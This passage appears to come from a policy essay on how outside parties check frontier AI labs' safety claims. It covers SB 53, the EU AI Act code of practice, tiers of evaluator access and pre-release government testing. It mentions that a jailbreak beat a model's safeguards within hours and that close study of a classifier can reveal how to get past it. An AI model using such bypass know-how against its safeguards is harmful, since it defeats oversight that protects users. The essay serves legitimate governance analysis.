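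An earlier example suggests that an outside review would be worthwhile. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems doing AI research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error had nothing to do with misuse, but a reader who saw only the summary could not have caught it.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. As enacted, it also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

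Most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a lab would rarely have to report a jailbreak it caught in time. The law also doesn't require a lab to publish how many harmless requests it blocks or how many harmful ones it misses. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, which would be useful to an outside reviewer, but it doesn't commit to publishing error rates for its safeguards.

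*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. But a year after the law passed, the report still lists much of the checking as work to be done. California needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. So far, SB 53 has done more to make companies describe their safeguards than to test whether those descriptions are accurate.

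In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Office therefore learns more than the public, which may see only a summary.

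The code also tells signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and the lab tells them little about the model. At the middle level, they get substantial information and can see some of the model's internal activity. At the highest, they can examine the whole model and train it further.

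More access helps evaluators find dangers they would otherwise miss, but it also creates risks. An evaluator who studies a classifier closely may learn how to get past it, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage these risks with secure access systems, confidentiality agreements and other measures common in older industries. Lack of time is easier to fix. The UK institute and the testing organization Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations last more than 20 working days.

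### What government testers see before release

Testing by the US government is voluntary, and Anthropic was already working with American and British government researchers before this year's US framework existed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in September 2025 that the researchers received systems at several stages of development, non-public versions, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and classifier data while trying to break those safeguards. This is much better access than bug bounty contestants get, and Anthropic changed its defenses in response to their findings.

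A voluntary arrangement can lapse at any release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. The institute could still test the model later, but by then the public was already using it as Fable 5.1, and attackers could have exploited any weakness before the institute found it.

Government testing also helps the public less when the results stay private. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic's summary for CAISI's findings on Fable 5's safeguards. The system card gives the UK institute's findings in the institute's own words, including the jailbreak that worked within hours and the warning against reading too much into that timing.
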